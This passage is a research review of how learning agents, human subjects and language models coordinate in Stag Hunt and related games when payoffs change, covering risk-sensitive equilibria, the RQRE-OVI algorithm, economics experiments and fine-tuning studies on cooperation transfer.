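In a Stag Hunt with h = 4, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 1, inferring intentions made little difference, and cooperation did not collapse suddenly with either kind of agent. Mahadew and Shock explain that nobody gains by deserting a hunter in this game, so the reason for a defection matters less. The mild payoffs probably also contributed, since the threshold for hunting is 0.5 and a partner that always intends to hunt still hunts 75% of the time at the highest noise level tested.

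Under harsher payoffs, less noise would be enough to make foraging the better choice. A selfish agent's reward depends on what its partner actually does, so even if the agent is certain that its partner means to hunt, it does better by foraging when the noise exceeds 1 − p*. In the running example, that limit is 25% at g = −2 but only about 8% at g = −10.

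## Learning policies that change smoothly with the payoffs

Softmax learners can switch from almost always hunting to almost always foraging after one small further drop in *g*. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues try to train agents whose behaviour can't jump like this. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each earn 1 if both choose the first action, *a* if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria. A rule that selects the payoff-dominant or risk-dominant equilibrium switches completely as *a* crosses 1, picking the first action when *a* is 0.999 and the second when *a* is 1.001.

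The same thing happens to a rule that selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the running example (h = 2, c = m = 1), it hunts at g = 0.001 and forages at g = −0.001. This is a particular problem for algorithms that repeatedly estimate the payoffs and recompute an equilibrium, because a small estimation error can reverse the policy from one episode to the next. Agents that gradually adjust an existing policy don't switch when g changes sign, though they may switch later.

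### The risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium

The risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium, which Eric Mazumdar and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the average payoff in a plain quantal response equilibrium with a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Each player i chooses the policy πᵢ that minimises

(1/τ) log E[exp(−τuᵢ)] + T Σ πᵢ(a) log πᵢ(a),

given the other player's policy. Here uᵢ is the player's payoff, averaged over its own randomising, and the expectation is over the partner's actions. The second term rewards randomness, with the temperature T as its weight. (The paper writes 1/ε for T, and its τ has nothing to do with the trust factor in the previous section.)

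The first term is the negative of Mohammadi and colleagues' risk formula with β = −τ. By this definition, a player with τ near zero is almost risk-neutral, and one with a larger τ is more risk-averse.

The formula has another interpretation. The agent imagines an adversary that can alter the partner's probabilities to hurt it, but pays a penalty for departing from the partner's true policy. The penalty is proportional to 1/τ, so a larger τ gives the adversary more freedom. In a Stag Hunt, the adversary makes the partner seem less likely to hunt. If the agent hunts with probability x and its partner with probability y, the agent behaves as if the partner's probability were q, where

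q/(1 − q) = [y/(1 − y)] × exp(−τ[x(h − g) + (1 − x)(c − m)]).

The agent's policy then satisfies

T ln(x/(1 − x)) = q(h − c) − (1 − q)(m − g),

which is the condition for softmax learners with q in place of y. Suppose h = 4, c = m = 2 and g = 0, and an agent that always hunts has a partner that hunts 95% of the time. The agent behaves as if its partner hunted 72% of the time when τ is 0.5, and only 26% when τ is 1.

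### When the policy changes at a bounded rate

A policy is Lipschitz continuous in the payoffs if there is a fixed number L such that changing every payoff by at most d changes the policy by at most L × d. Gonzales and colleagues give L as c/μ, where c is a constant (not the payoff) and μ = T + τα, with α measuring how sharply the adversary's penalty curves. With neither the randomness term nor risk aversion, an agent's objective is linear in its probability of hunting, so the best probability jumps between 0 and 1 when the slope changes sign. These two terms add curvature, which puts the best probability between 0 and 1, and a small change in payoffs then moves it only slightly.

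But this only makes each agent's response to a fixed partner smooth. Take the game above with τ = 0 and both agents hunting half the time. If the partner's behaviour stayed fixed, a small rise in g would raise the agent's hunting rate by 1/(8T) times as much. When the partner responds too, each agent's increase encourages the other, and the total effect is 1/(8(T − 1)) times the rise in g. As T falls towards 1, this grows without limit while c/μ stays finite. Below T = 1, the game has three equilibria. The bound therefore needs a further condition that limits how strongly the agents react to each other. (The paper also states that the plain quantal response equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature, but the running example has three at T = 0.2 and g = 0.)

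Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* that if two agents are sufficiently risk-averse and sufficiently random, their equilibrium is unique and varies smoothly with the payoffs. They give each agent an imaginary adversary and treat the adversaries as players too, which makes a four-player game. Each agent's gain is its adversary's loss, so the payoffs cancel, and the two real agents affect each other only through the penalties. The condition depends only on the agents' risk aversion and randomness, so a designer can meet it in any game.

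In many Stag Hunts, however, meeting this condition rules out reliable cooperation. If p* is at least one half and the partner hunts half the time, hunting earns no more than foraging on average, and risk aversion makes it even less attractive. The equation above then implies that there is always an equilibrium in which both agents hunt at most half the time, so if the equilibrium is unique, it must be this one.

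This applies to the game with payoffs 4, 2 and 0, because its p* is 0.5. At T = 0.2, the equilibrium becomes unique once τ exceeds about 1.5, and the agents then forage almost always. With no risk aversion, it becomes unique once T reaches 1, and the agents then hunt exactly half the time. In both cases they average about 2 per round, although they could earn 4 by hunting together. When p* is low enough, agents can cooperate and still change their policies smoothly with the payoffs. The softmax learners at g = 0.5 in the running example do both, since their only equilibrium is to hunt almost always.

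### The learning algorithm

To learn such policies in games with many states, Gonzales and colleagues developed an algorithm called RQRE-OVI. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step to the first:

1. It fits a linear formula to past experience, predicting the long-run value to each agent of every combination of moves.
2. It adds a bonus to the value of situations it has seldom seen, which encourages exploration.
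3. It treats the values in each state as a payoff table and computes the risk-sensitive equilibrium of that table.

The agents then play an episode with these policies, adding the results to the data for later fits. Step 3 uses both agents' values, so the procedure is a joint computation rather than reactive training.

The paper proves a bound on regret, the total amount an agent could have gained over all episodes by switching its policy alone. Apart from approximation errors, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average per episode shrinks. Agents can have low regret without hunting. Two agents that always forage have nothing to gain by switching alone, so they can have almost no regret while earning half of what they could.

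The bound also becomes looser as T rises, because the randomness term widens the range of possible values. A designer who raises T therefore gets policies that are less sensitive to errors in the payoffs, but a weaker guarantee about how well the agents do. With no randomness term and no risk aversion, the method finds Nash equilibria, which can change abruptly when the payoffs change slightly.

### The dynamic Stag Hunt

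The main test for this report is a Stag Hunt on a 9×9 grid, adapted from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games for testing how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. The grid has four stags in the corners and four hares near the agents' starting points. An agent picks up an animal by walking over it and can swap it for the other kind. The two agents receive payoffs when they are next to each other, both are carrying an animal, and at least one chooses to interact. They get 4 each if both hold stags and 2 each if both hold hares. If they hold different animals, the stag-holder gets 0 and the hare-holder gets 2. Both then return to starting points with nothing, and play continues until the episode ends after 75 steps.

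In the grid, each agent can see what its partner is carrying before they interact, so the choice is less risky than in the payoff table, but stags take longer to reach. The conclusion about unique equilibria therefore doesn't directly apply to the grid.

After 5,000 episodes of training, agents with τ of 0.5 or more hunted together and earned team returns near 60 per episode, while agents with τ of 0.05 or less foraged and earned returns near 20. Two comparison methods, one computing Nash equilibria and the other plain quantal response equilibria, also led to hunting.

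The returns differ by more than the payoffs do. If nearly all interactions were of one kind, 60 points would mean about 7.5 joint hunts per episode, and 20 points would mean only 5 exchanges of hares. The foragers thus seem to have interacted less often, even though hares were closer, so choosing the safer animal doesn't fully explain their lower return.

### Which agents were risk-averse?

These results are the opposite of what the definition of τ implies. The table shows how often a partner would have to hunt before always hunting does better than always foraging, calculated from the payoff table and the paper's risk formula.

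| τ | Hunting threshold by the definition | Behaviour in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50% | Foraging |
| 0.05 | 52% | Foraging |
| 0.5 | 73% | Hunting |
| 1 | 88% | Hunting |

By the definition, an agent with τ = 0.005 is almost risk-neutral and should behave much like the plain quantal response agents, which hunted. Instead it foraged. In their discussion of the experiment, Gonzales and colleagues describe the agents with low τ as more risk-averse. They argue in an appendix that raising τ weakens the adversary's penalty and so brings the agent closer to risk neutrality, but a weaker penalty makes the agent more risk-averse.

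The most likely explanation is that the experiment multiplied the penalty by τ, while the definition divides by it. A similar reversal would explain the values of the other parameter, ε, which the paper reports as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another. If ε were 1/T, as defined, an action worth 4 more than another would be at most 1.5 times as likely. Agents would then move almost at random and could hardly have earned 60 points. The reported values make sense if ε is T itself. I therefore think strongly risk-averse agents foraged and less risk-averse ones hunted, as the theory predicts.

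### Robustness that comes from foraging

To test robustness, Gonzales and colleagues replaced the trained partner's move with a fixed one, such as a step in a set direction, with probability δ at each step. They measured retention, the return at a given δ divided by the return at δ = 0. In the Stag Hunt, the agents with low τ retained most of their return at every δ tested, while retention fell sharply for the agents that hunted.

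A policy can retain more of its return than another and still earn less. A forager that keeps all of its team's 20 points does worse than a hunter that keeps 40% of 60, which is 24. The hunters would have to lose two thirds of their return before foraging became the better policy. The foragers are stable largely because a hare is worth 2 whatever the partner does. For the same reason, they would hardly respond if the payoff for a joint hunt rose from 4 to 5, even though they would then be missing out on more.

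The experiment also kept the payoffs fixed at 4, 2 and 0 and varied the partner instead. So the only evidence on changing payoffs is still the mathematical bound, which holds only under certain conditions.

The second test game, Overcooked, is a cooking game with no safe alternative like foraging. Returns with the usual partner were similar across levels of risk aversion, but moderately risk-averse agents were more robust. At δ = 0.3, they retained 60–80% of their performance, while both comparison methods and the less risk-averse agents retained less than 40%.

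In Overcooked, the researchers also paired agents trained with different algorithms. The moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as partners trained to play Nash equilibria. Both cooks receive the same reward for delivering a soup, so the gap must come from the extra rewards for steps such as picking up a plate. The risk-averse agents did more of the rewarded work, but the pairs didn't necessarily deliver more soup. According to the paper's appendix, all experiments used a single random seed, although the published self-play curves average five seeds. Variation between training runs could therefore account for some of the differences in these partner tests.

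### Melting Pot's tests of unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes three Stag Hunt tests that place trained agents among bots they have never met. In the first, one agent joins seven bots that mostly hunt stags, and should hunt stags too. In the second, the seven bots mostly hunt hares, and the agent should too. In the third, two agents join six "grim reciprocators", which start by hunting stags but switch to hares for the rest of the episode once any partner has played hare against them.

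An agent that always forages would do well only in the second test. An agent that always hunts would do well in the first and third, but the third penalizes agents that explore. If an agent forages by mistake 5% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of completing 20 encounters with a grim reciprocator without triggering retaliation.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) adds more forgiving bots, which give up only after two or three such disappointments. With a bot that gives up after three, the same agent's chance of getting through 20 encounters rises to 92%. Another test mixes bots that always hunt stags with bots that always hunt hares. The best approach is to identify the stag hunters and seek them out, much as the adaptive agent in Monster-Hunt hunted only with partners that hunted. A smooth response to payoffs doesn't help an agent choose partners this way, since the payoffs are the same with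 every partner.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) also changes the game. It uses six Melting Pot games, including Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and trains agents on five before testing them on the sixth. Such an agent has to work out whether hunting with a partner is still worthwhile and whether this partner will hunt.

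## People playing stag hunts whose payoffs change

Few of the artificial agents described so far faced new payoffs after learning under earlier ones. Experimental economists have studied how people respond to such changes since the early 1990s. In a typical experiment, students play at computers with anonymous partners for money, and see a different payoff table after some rounds. Unlike most learning agents, the students can read the new table, and they know that their partners can too.

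### A different Stag Hunt every round

Economists in the 1990s generally expected people who repeatedly played a Stag Hunt with fixed payoffs to settle on the risk-dominant outcome. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2000), in *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions*, changed the payoffs every round and found that the groups that settled on a convention all chose hunting. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, repeated the experiment with the same series of games.

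Groups of eight played 75 rounds in changing pairs. The payoffs were h = 370 + ε, c = m = y + ε and g = ε, where y was a random number from 1 to 369 and ε a random number from 1 to 50. Because ε cancels out, the threshold was p* = y/370, which could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The experimenters also randomly switched whether action A or B meant hunting.

In the first round, 51% of people hunted. Over the last 15 rounds, eight of the twelve groups hunted at least 80% of the time, and four of these hunted every time. A ninth group hunted 79% of the time. Foraging was risk-dominant in eight of those 15 games, but no group settled on foraging or on choosing whichever action was risk-dominant.

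Simple learners might do something similar. Suppose an agent ignores the changes in payoffs and learns a single hunting rate for the whole series. The average value of y is 185, so hunting has the higher average payoff if the agent's partner hunts more than half the time. Two such agents that started above one half would learn to hunt in every game. The games with lower thresholds would thus lead them to hunt even in games with thresholds near 1, where they would probably never have learned to hunt if they had played only those games.

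But this agent would have to know which action was hunting, which people had to work out from the table. An ordinary Q-learner that kept one value for A and another for B would learn nothing useful, because the labels kept switching. The averaging account also doesn't explain why no group settled on foraging, since groups in which about half the members hunt at first should be as likely to end up foraging as hunting.

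### Why theory predicted the opposite

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that slight uncertainty about the payoffs can make the risk-dominant action the only reasonable choice. Suppose hunting together yields 1, hunting alone yields 0 and foraging yields Q, so p* equals Q. Each player sees Q with a small private error. Occasionally, the best action doesn't depend on what the partner does, because Q falls below 0, which makes hunting best, or rises above 1, which makes foraging best.

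A player who sees a Q below 0 will hunt. If a player sees exactly 0, the partner is equally likely to have seen a lower number or a higher one, so the partner will hunt with probability at least one half. Hunting then earns at least 0.5 on average and foraging earns 0, so this player hunts too. Players who see slightly higher numbers can count on that, and the argument repeats until Q reaches 0.5. The same reasoning works down from 1 for foraging, so everyone hunts below 0.5 and forages above it, however small the errors are.

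Economists call such games global games. According to Morris and Shin (2000), they often have a unique equilibrium, and when the noise is negligible, players in symmetric two-action games choose as if they had "diffuse" beliefs about what others will do. With two players, each player acts as if the partner were equally likely to hunt or forage.

The series of games that led people to hunt closely resembles this setup, except that everyone saw the payoffs exactly. An experiment published in 2018 compared the two versions. Groups of eight played 100 rounds in which hunting paid 500 if the partner also hunted and 100 if the partner foraged, while the payoff for foraging varied. Some groups saw that payoff exactly, and others received private, noisy readings of it. In theory, people with noisy readings should switch to foraging when it pays more than 300. In both versions, most people kept hunting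 until foraging paid much more than 300, and play approached the payoff-dominant switching point of 500.

People's comments afterwards suggest that their initial optimism mattered. The most common rule they reported was to hunt whenever foraging paid less than 500. In the groups that switched to foraging at much lower payoffs, many members had begun with low switching points, and the others lowered theirs after failing to coordinate.

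Artificial learners might follow the theory more closely than people did. *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2017) cites a model by Steiner and Stewart in which short-sighted players learn from similar games, so an action can spread from one game to the next without anyone reasoning about what others believe. A neural network that receives the payoffs as input also generalises between games with similar payoffs, so its behaviour in the extreme games could spread in the same way to games with intermediate payoffs.

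### How well payoffs predict hunting

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data from eight earlier experiments, in which 970 people played Stag Hunts with 18 sets of payoffs. People hunted more when the threshold was lower, and this relationship was stronger in the eighth round than in the first. But hunting rates varied from 0% to 90% among games where foraging was risk-dominant, so risk dominance alone predicted behavior poorly.

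The earlier experiments covered a narrow range of thresholds, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment. In each of 15 rounds, each person had a new partner and chose an action in 16 Stag Hunts shown together on the screen. All 16 games had h = 90 and m = 60. The table shows six of them.

| c | g | p* | Hunting in round 1 | Hunting in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
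| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

(In half of the 16 games, c is below m, which Peysakhovich and Lerer's definition excludes, but the threshold formula still applies.)

The threshold rule for simple learners correctly predicts whether hunting rises or falls between the first and last rounds in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, p* was between 0.43 and 0.55, and hunting fell even though the share of people hunting started above p*. This is good evidence that people who stay with one payoff table learn roughly as the simple models assume.

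People's attitudes to risk mattered less than they do in the models of risk-sensitive agents. In some sessions, Dal Bó and colleagues paid people in chances of winning a fixed prize, which was meant to make them risk-neutral, but this hardly changed how people played.

People who played just one of these games for the whole session hunted much more than those who played all 16. When that one game had c = 65 and g = 20, hunting rose over time even though foraging was risk-dominant. Single games with five actions produced about as much hunting as single games with two, which counts against Dal Bó and colleagues' suspicion that people hunted less across 16 games because they had too much to think about.

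People played many different games in both experiments, yet they hunted more in the 75-round series than in the 16-game experiment. Average payoffs can't explain the difference, because averaging the 16 tables gives a threshold of exactly 0.5, the same as in the 75-round series. Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Each person in the 75-round series met the same seven partners ten or eleven times each, whereas nobody in the 16-game experiment met the same partner twice. Among the earlier experiments with a threshold of 0.8, hunting was also more common where the same pairs could expect to meet more often.

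### From the Stag Hunt to the Prisoner's Dilemma and back

Duffy and Fehr tested whether people who had learned to cooperate in one game would continue in another. They kept h = 20, m = 10 and g = 0, and changed only c, the "temptation" payoff for foraging while the partner hunts. The game is a Stag Hunt when c is 10 or 15, with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.67, and a Prisoner's Dilemma when c is 25 or 30.

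The 140 students played in 14 groups of ten, paired at random within their group in each round. After each round, a die roll gave the current sequence of rounds a five in six chance of continuing. Payoffs could change only between sequences. Each group played about 30 rounds with one value of c, about 30 with another, and then somewhat fewer with the first value again. The percentages are the share of choices to hunt (or cooperate).

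| Order of c | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 10, 30 | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| 10, 30, 10 | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| 25, 15, 25 | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| 15, 25, 15 | 68% | 5% | 67% |

Experience with the previous game made little difference. In the groups that went from c = 30 to c = 10, fewer than 10% cooperated in the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but 90% hunted in the first round of the Stag Hunt.

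In theory, the threat of future defection could have sustained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma even with changing partners. If everyone who meets a defector then defects for good, one defection eventually spreads through the group and hurts whoever started it. This works only if everyone follows this rule. People who had just been hunting together cooperated less at the start of the Prisoner's Dilemma (40% for c = 30 and 28% for c = 25) than people who began the session with that game (60% and 43%).

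A precedent carried over in two of the 14 groups, and in both it was a failure to cooperate. One group that had defected when c was 25 hunted only 9% of the time when c fell to 15, while the other three groups in the same position hunted at least 78% of the time. Another group learned to forage at c = 15, defected at c = 25, and mostly foraged again when c returned to 15. Both groups played the more similar pair of games.

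The threshold rule explains most of what happened once a group was in a new Stag Hunt. Across all groups, 21 stages were Stag Hunts. In 19 of them, the first-round hunting rate was above the threshold, p*, and in 18 of those 19 the group went on to hunt more than 70% of the time. In the remaining two stages, only 40% of players hunted in the first round, below the threshold of 67%, and both groups ended up foraging.

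The rule doesn't explain where the first-round rate came from. Ordinary learning agents would keep their old rate, so a pair that hunted less than 10% of the time when c was 30 would go on foraging when c fell to 10. People didn't carry over their old rate because they looked at the new payoffs and expected others to respond to those payoffs too. An artificial agent could do this only if it received the payoffs as input and had already learned how to use them.

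The design may have exaggerated how readily people start afresh. The computer showed one payoff table in red and the other in black, and the instructions warned that the payoffs might change, so some people may have felt they were supposed to behave differently. Duffy and Fehr doubt that this is the whole explanation, since people in the second stage behaved much like people who played the same game in the first stage. They also cite earlier experiments in which behavior did carry over from one game to another. Knez and Camerer found that successful coordination made people more cooperative in a later Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, and Peysakhovich and Rand found that people who had experienced a cooperative norm treated strangers better in other games.

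### When payoffs change in small steps

History mattered far more in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2011), which changed the payoffs gradually. Fixed groups of four played a version of the weak-link game for 60 rounds. Each member chose an effort of 1.5 or 6 and earned, in dollars, the lowest effort in the group minus a cost times their own effort. With a cost between 0 and 1, this is a four-person Stag Hunt. High effort is worthwhile if the chance that all three others choose it is greater than the cost, so at a cost of 0.5, each of them must choose it about 79% of the time.

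In half the groups, the cost rose from −0.05 to 1.05 and then fell again. In the other half, it fell first and then rose. The table shows how often all four members chose high effort when the cost was 0.5.

| Path of the cost | First time at 0.5 | Second time at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | 85% | 56% |
| High, low, high | 13% | 69% |

The payoffs were identical in all four cases. Temporarily cutting the cost of effort raised full cooperation from 13% to 69%. The cost briefly fell below zero, which made high effort the best choice whatever the others did, and many groups kept cooperating as the cost rose again. Romero cites similar results from Brandts and Cooper, who temporarily paid groups a bonus for coordinating, and from Weber, who started with small groups and gradually added members.

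People carried their habits over here but not in Duffy and Fehr's experiment. Staying with the same three partners probably helped. The small steps may also have mattered, because a slight change in the cost gives people little reason to expect others to behave differently. A habit is also easier to keep if it remains an equilibrium, as high effort did at every cost between 0 and 1.

This result could well carry over to artificial learners, since it requires only that agents keep doing what has worked with their current partners. Romero derives it from quantal response equilibrium, which also produces hysteresis in softmax Q-learners, and proves that larger groups show it at lower sensitivity to payoffs. Reward randomisation relies on the same persistence when agents return to the original game.

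People kept choosing high effort for longer than most learners would. When the rising cost reached 0.99, 66% of them still chose it. High effort paid 6 cents if everyone else chose it too and lost $4.44 if anyone did not, while low effort paid about 2 cents for certain. If four agents each chose at random one time in a hundred and otherwise chose high effort, each would have a 98.5% chance that the other three all chose high effort, and low effort would pay more on average.

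### Applying a lesson to an unfamiliar game

After the 75 Stag Hunts, Cooper and Van Huyck had the same groups of eight play a game that looked quite different. Each person chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned the most by matching the number at a particular position among the other seven choices, such as the lowest or the fourth lowest. The position changed every round. Everyone choosing the same number is always an equilibrium, and it pays 140 points if the number is 1 and 260 if it is 7.

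People with Stag Hunt experience chose higher numbers than people without it, mainly when they had to match one of the lower choices. Groups that had hunted more also chose higher numbers. Whether they had hunted in the first round made no difference, so the effect seems to come from what they learned rather than how cooperative they were at the start. With only twelve groups, the evidence for the link between hunting and later choices is modest (p = 0.06 in the most cautious test).

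No action in the Stag Hunt corresponds to choosing a 7, so people could not have been repeating a habit. They seem to have learned something more general, such as "aim for the outcome that is best for everyone". An agent that had learned only the value of hunting could not apply what it learned to the new game.

The experiment began when Van Huyck bet Cooper $5 that people who had learned to hunt would also succeed in an eight-person game where the lowest choice determines everyone's payoff. Both groups they tested learned to hunt, then quickly fell to the safe choice in the new game. Cooper points out that if each person follows the lesson 80% of the time, seven partners all follow it only 21% of the time. A lesson that most people have learned can therefore work with one partner in a Stag Hunt but fail in a game that needs everyone.

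### Learning without understanding the rules

People don't always distinguish carefully between games. Cooper and Van Huyck predicted this with a reinforcement model that could also describe an artificial agent. After each round, the agent adds its payoff to the weight of the action it took, and it chooses each action in proportion to its weight. When it plays a different game, it multiplies what it learned in other games by 1 − σ, where σ is between 0 and 1. At σ = 0, the agent treats all the games as the same, and at σ = 1, it learns each one separately. Unless σ is 1, experience with other games makes its choices too high in games that favour low numbers and too low in games that favour high ones.

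Among people without Stag Hunt experience, groups that saw a new position every round adjusted their choices to it less than groups that always had the same one. In the groups with changing positions, the previous round's result affected the next choice just as strongly when the two games were very different as when they were similar. Over 42 rounds, the average choice rose from 4.27 to 5.16 in groups with a fixed position but fell from 4.22 to 4.12 in groups with a changing one. Mixing games therefore does not reliably improve coordination for people, or probably for agents that lump different games together.

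Older results also suggest that some of people's behavior in coordination games needs little insight. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) uses the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on evolution to explain the patterns in several such experiments as gradual adaptation to uncertainty about what others would do.

When an experiment hides some of the payoffs, people's situation is closer to that of artificial learners, which often don't know what their partners earn. *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, by Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Feltovich and Oda had people play six games, including the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with incomplete information about payoffs. Pairs who stayed together often coordinated better, earned more and settled into a stable pattern of play faster than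 people whose partner changed every round.

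## Language models trained in one game and tested in others

A language model receives a game as text, so like the students in those experiments, it can change its choice when given a new payoff table. Researchers can also train it on one game by reinforcement learning and then test it on another. But its earlier training text already included a lot about the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, so it may cooperate for reasons that have little to do with the reinforcement learning.

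### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its partner was either tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, or another language model that was also learning. They compared several rewards:

- The selfish reward is the model's own payoff.
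- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, which is equivalent to α = 0.5.
- The deontological reward is a penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated on the previous move. A further version adds this penalty to the model's own payoff.

Some models were trained first with the selfish reward and then with a moral one in the same game, and they unlearned their selfish strategy.

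Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models in other matrix games, including a Stag Hunt with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0. They report that certain moral strategies carried over to several of these games, but they plot the rates without giving exact numbers.

A high rate of hunting in this Stag Hunt would be weak evidence that a model had learned to value its partner's payoff. The pair earns a total of 8 if both hunt, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so a utilitarian agent should hunt whatever its partner does. Swapping the two highest payoffs turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma with totals of 6, 4 and 2, where a utilitarian agent should also always cooperate. A model that had only learned to cooperate every time would therefore act the same as a utilitarian agent in both games. A selfish model might also hunt in the Stag Hunt, since hunting gives it the higher expected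 payoff whenever its partner is more than 50% likely to hunt (p* = 0.5).

*MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the training and test games are too alike, and the training too long, to show that the models generalise.

### Preference, habit or recall

Apparent transfer has at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned a preference, such as valuing both players' payoffs. It may have learned a habit of choosing a particular label, such as "A". Or it may recognise a famous game and repeat what people usually write about it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that cooperated in training.

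| Change at test time | Learned preference | Habit tied to labels | Recall of a known game |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels for the actions | Keeps cooperating | Has no reason to cooperate | Keeps cooperating if it recognises the game |
| The two labels trade places | Switches label | Keeps the old label | Switches label if it recognises the game |
| An unfamiliar game with the old labels | Follows the payoffs | Keeps the old label | Has nothing to recall |
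| Payoffs that should reverse the preferred action | Changes its action | Keeps the old label | Changes only if it recognises a different game |

Tennant and colleagues included tests with new labels, swapped labels and a rearranged payoff table. The first two can reveal whether a model's choices depend on the labels, and the third whether they depend on the order of the text. None of them rules out recall of the Stag Hunt, because all three keep its payoff structure.

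The labels given to actions affect a model's choices even before training. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used the same Gemma model, with pairs of labels chosen so that the untrained model took a given action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Matching Pennies. If labels had the same effect in a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 0.5, two models that started out hunting 75% of the time would learn to hunt, and two that started at 25% would learn to forage. The choice of labels could then matter as much as the prosocial rewards did in earlier experiments.

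*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of a Prisoner's Dilemma while preserving its structure. When the actions were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated 100% of the time or close to it, regardless of the framing, the hints or the payoff values. When the labels were "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an erratic mixture of the two actions. So these models had been responding more to the meaning of the word "Cooperate" than to the payoffs.

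Neutral letters can also introduce a bias. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that a model under certain conditions put too much probability on the action called A, even when the researchers listed B first. An experimenter who only changes the order of the actions would therefore miss this bias.

Other evidence points to recall. The study that replaced "Cooperate" with "Circle" also used 48 randomly generated games with neutral wording. It concludes that one model's tendency to defect depended on recognising the named game rather than working out the payoffs.

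*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, argues that models in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments must be reasoning, because they met opponents they could not have memorised, played in distinct styles and explained how they were adapting. This is evidence that the models had not memorised whole matches. But a model could recall a general strategy such as tit-for-tat and apply it to a new opponent, and it could recall the explanation too. Unfamiliar payoffs would be a better test of reasoning than unfamiliar opponents.

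### Training a way of reasoning

The widest transfer came from training a model to imitate written reasoning. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied repeated games in which models could see earlier rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one model cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 20.6% when it saw the last 80. Replacing the real history with invented cooperative rounds restored much of the cooperation, so a model's behaviour can change greatly even when its weights and the payoffs stay the same.

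They then fine-tuned another model, Mistral-7B, on explanations from a public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. They selected explanations that considered the long term, regardless of the action that followed. With 80 rounds of history, the fine-tuned model cooperated more in all four games they tested, by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points. It had not been trained on three of these games.

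A habit of picking one label can't explain this, because the cooperative action had a different label in the new games. However, 98% of the selected explanations ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general rather than to think ahead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their selection reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. They could test it by training a second model on explanations that end in cooperation but ignore the long term. If that model transferred equally well, thinking ahead would not be the cause.

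Researchers can also state the intended preference in advance as an explicit formula. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for a selfish agent and for a moral one in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate those choices. The formula lets anyone calculate what the model should do with a new payoff table, including when it should stop cooperating.

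### Language models that learn against each other

Language models often start out cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning can remove this tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families in three social dilemmas. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that they disguised by leaving out its name and calling the actions A and B. At first, all the models earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their earnings gradually fell to that level.

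Piche and colleagues prevented this in most runs with Advantage Alignment, which changes the policy gradient update. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the baseline. To the agent's own advantage in each round, the method adds a term proportional to

(partner's advantage) × (discounted sum of the agent's earlier advantages).

This term reinforces actions that help the agent's partner if the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has been doing badly. The agent needs its partner's advantages only during training.

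Across three runs of each version, models trained with this term averaged 2.96 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 1.0 without it. In the main experiments, two of the eight runs of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B in a game with messages, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

Another of their games comes closer to a test of changing payoffs. Two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and these values, which both players can see, change every round. The pair does best when each item goes to whoever values it more, but each player gains in the short term by claiming everything. Pairs trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for pairs that always claimed everything.

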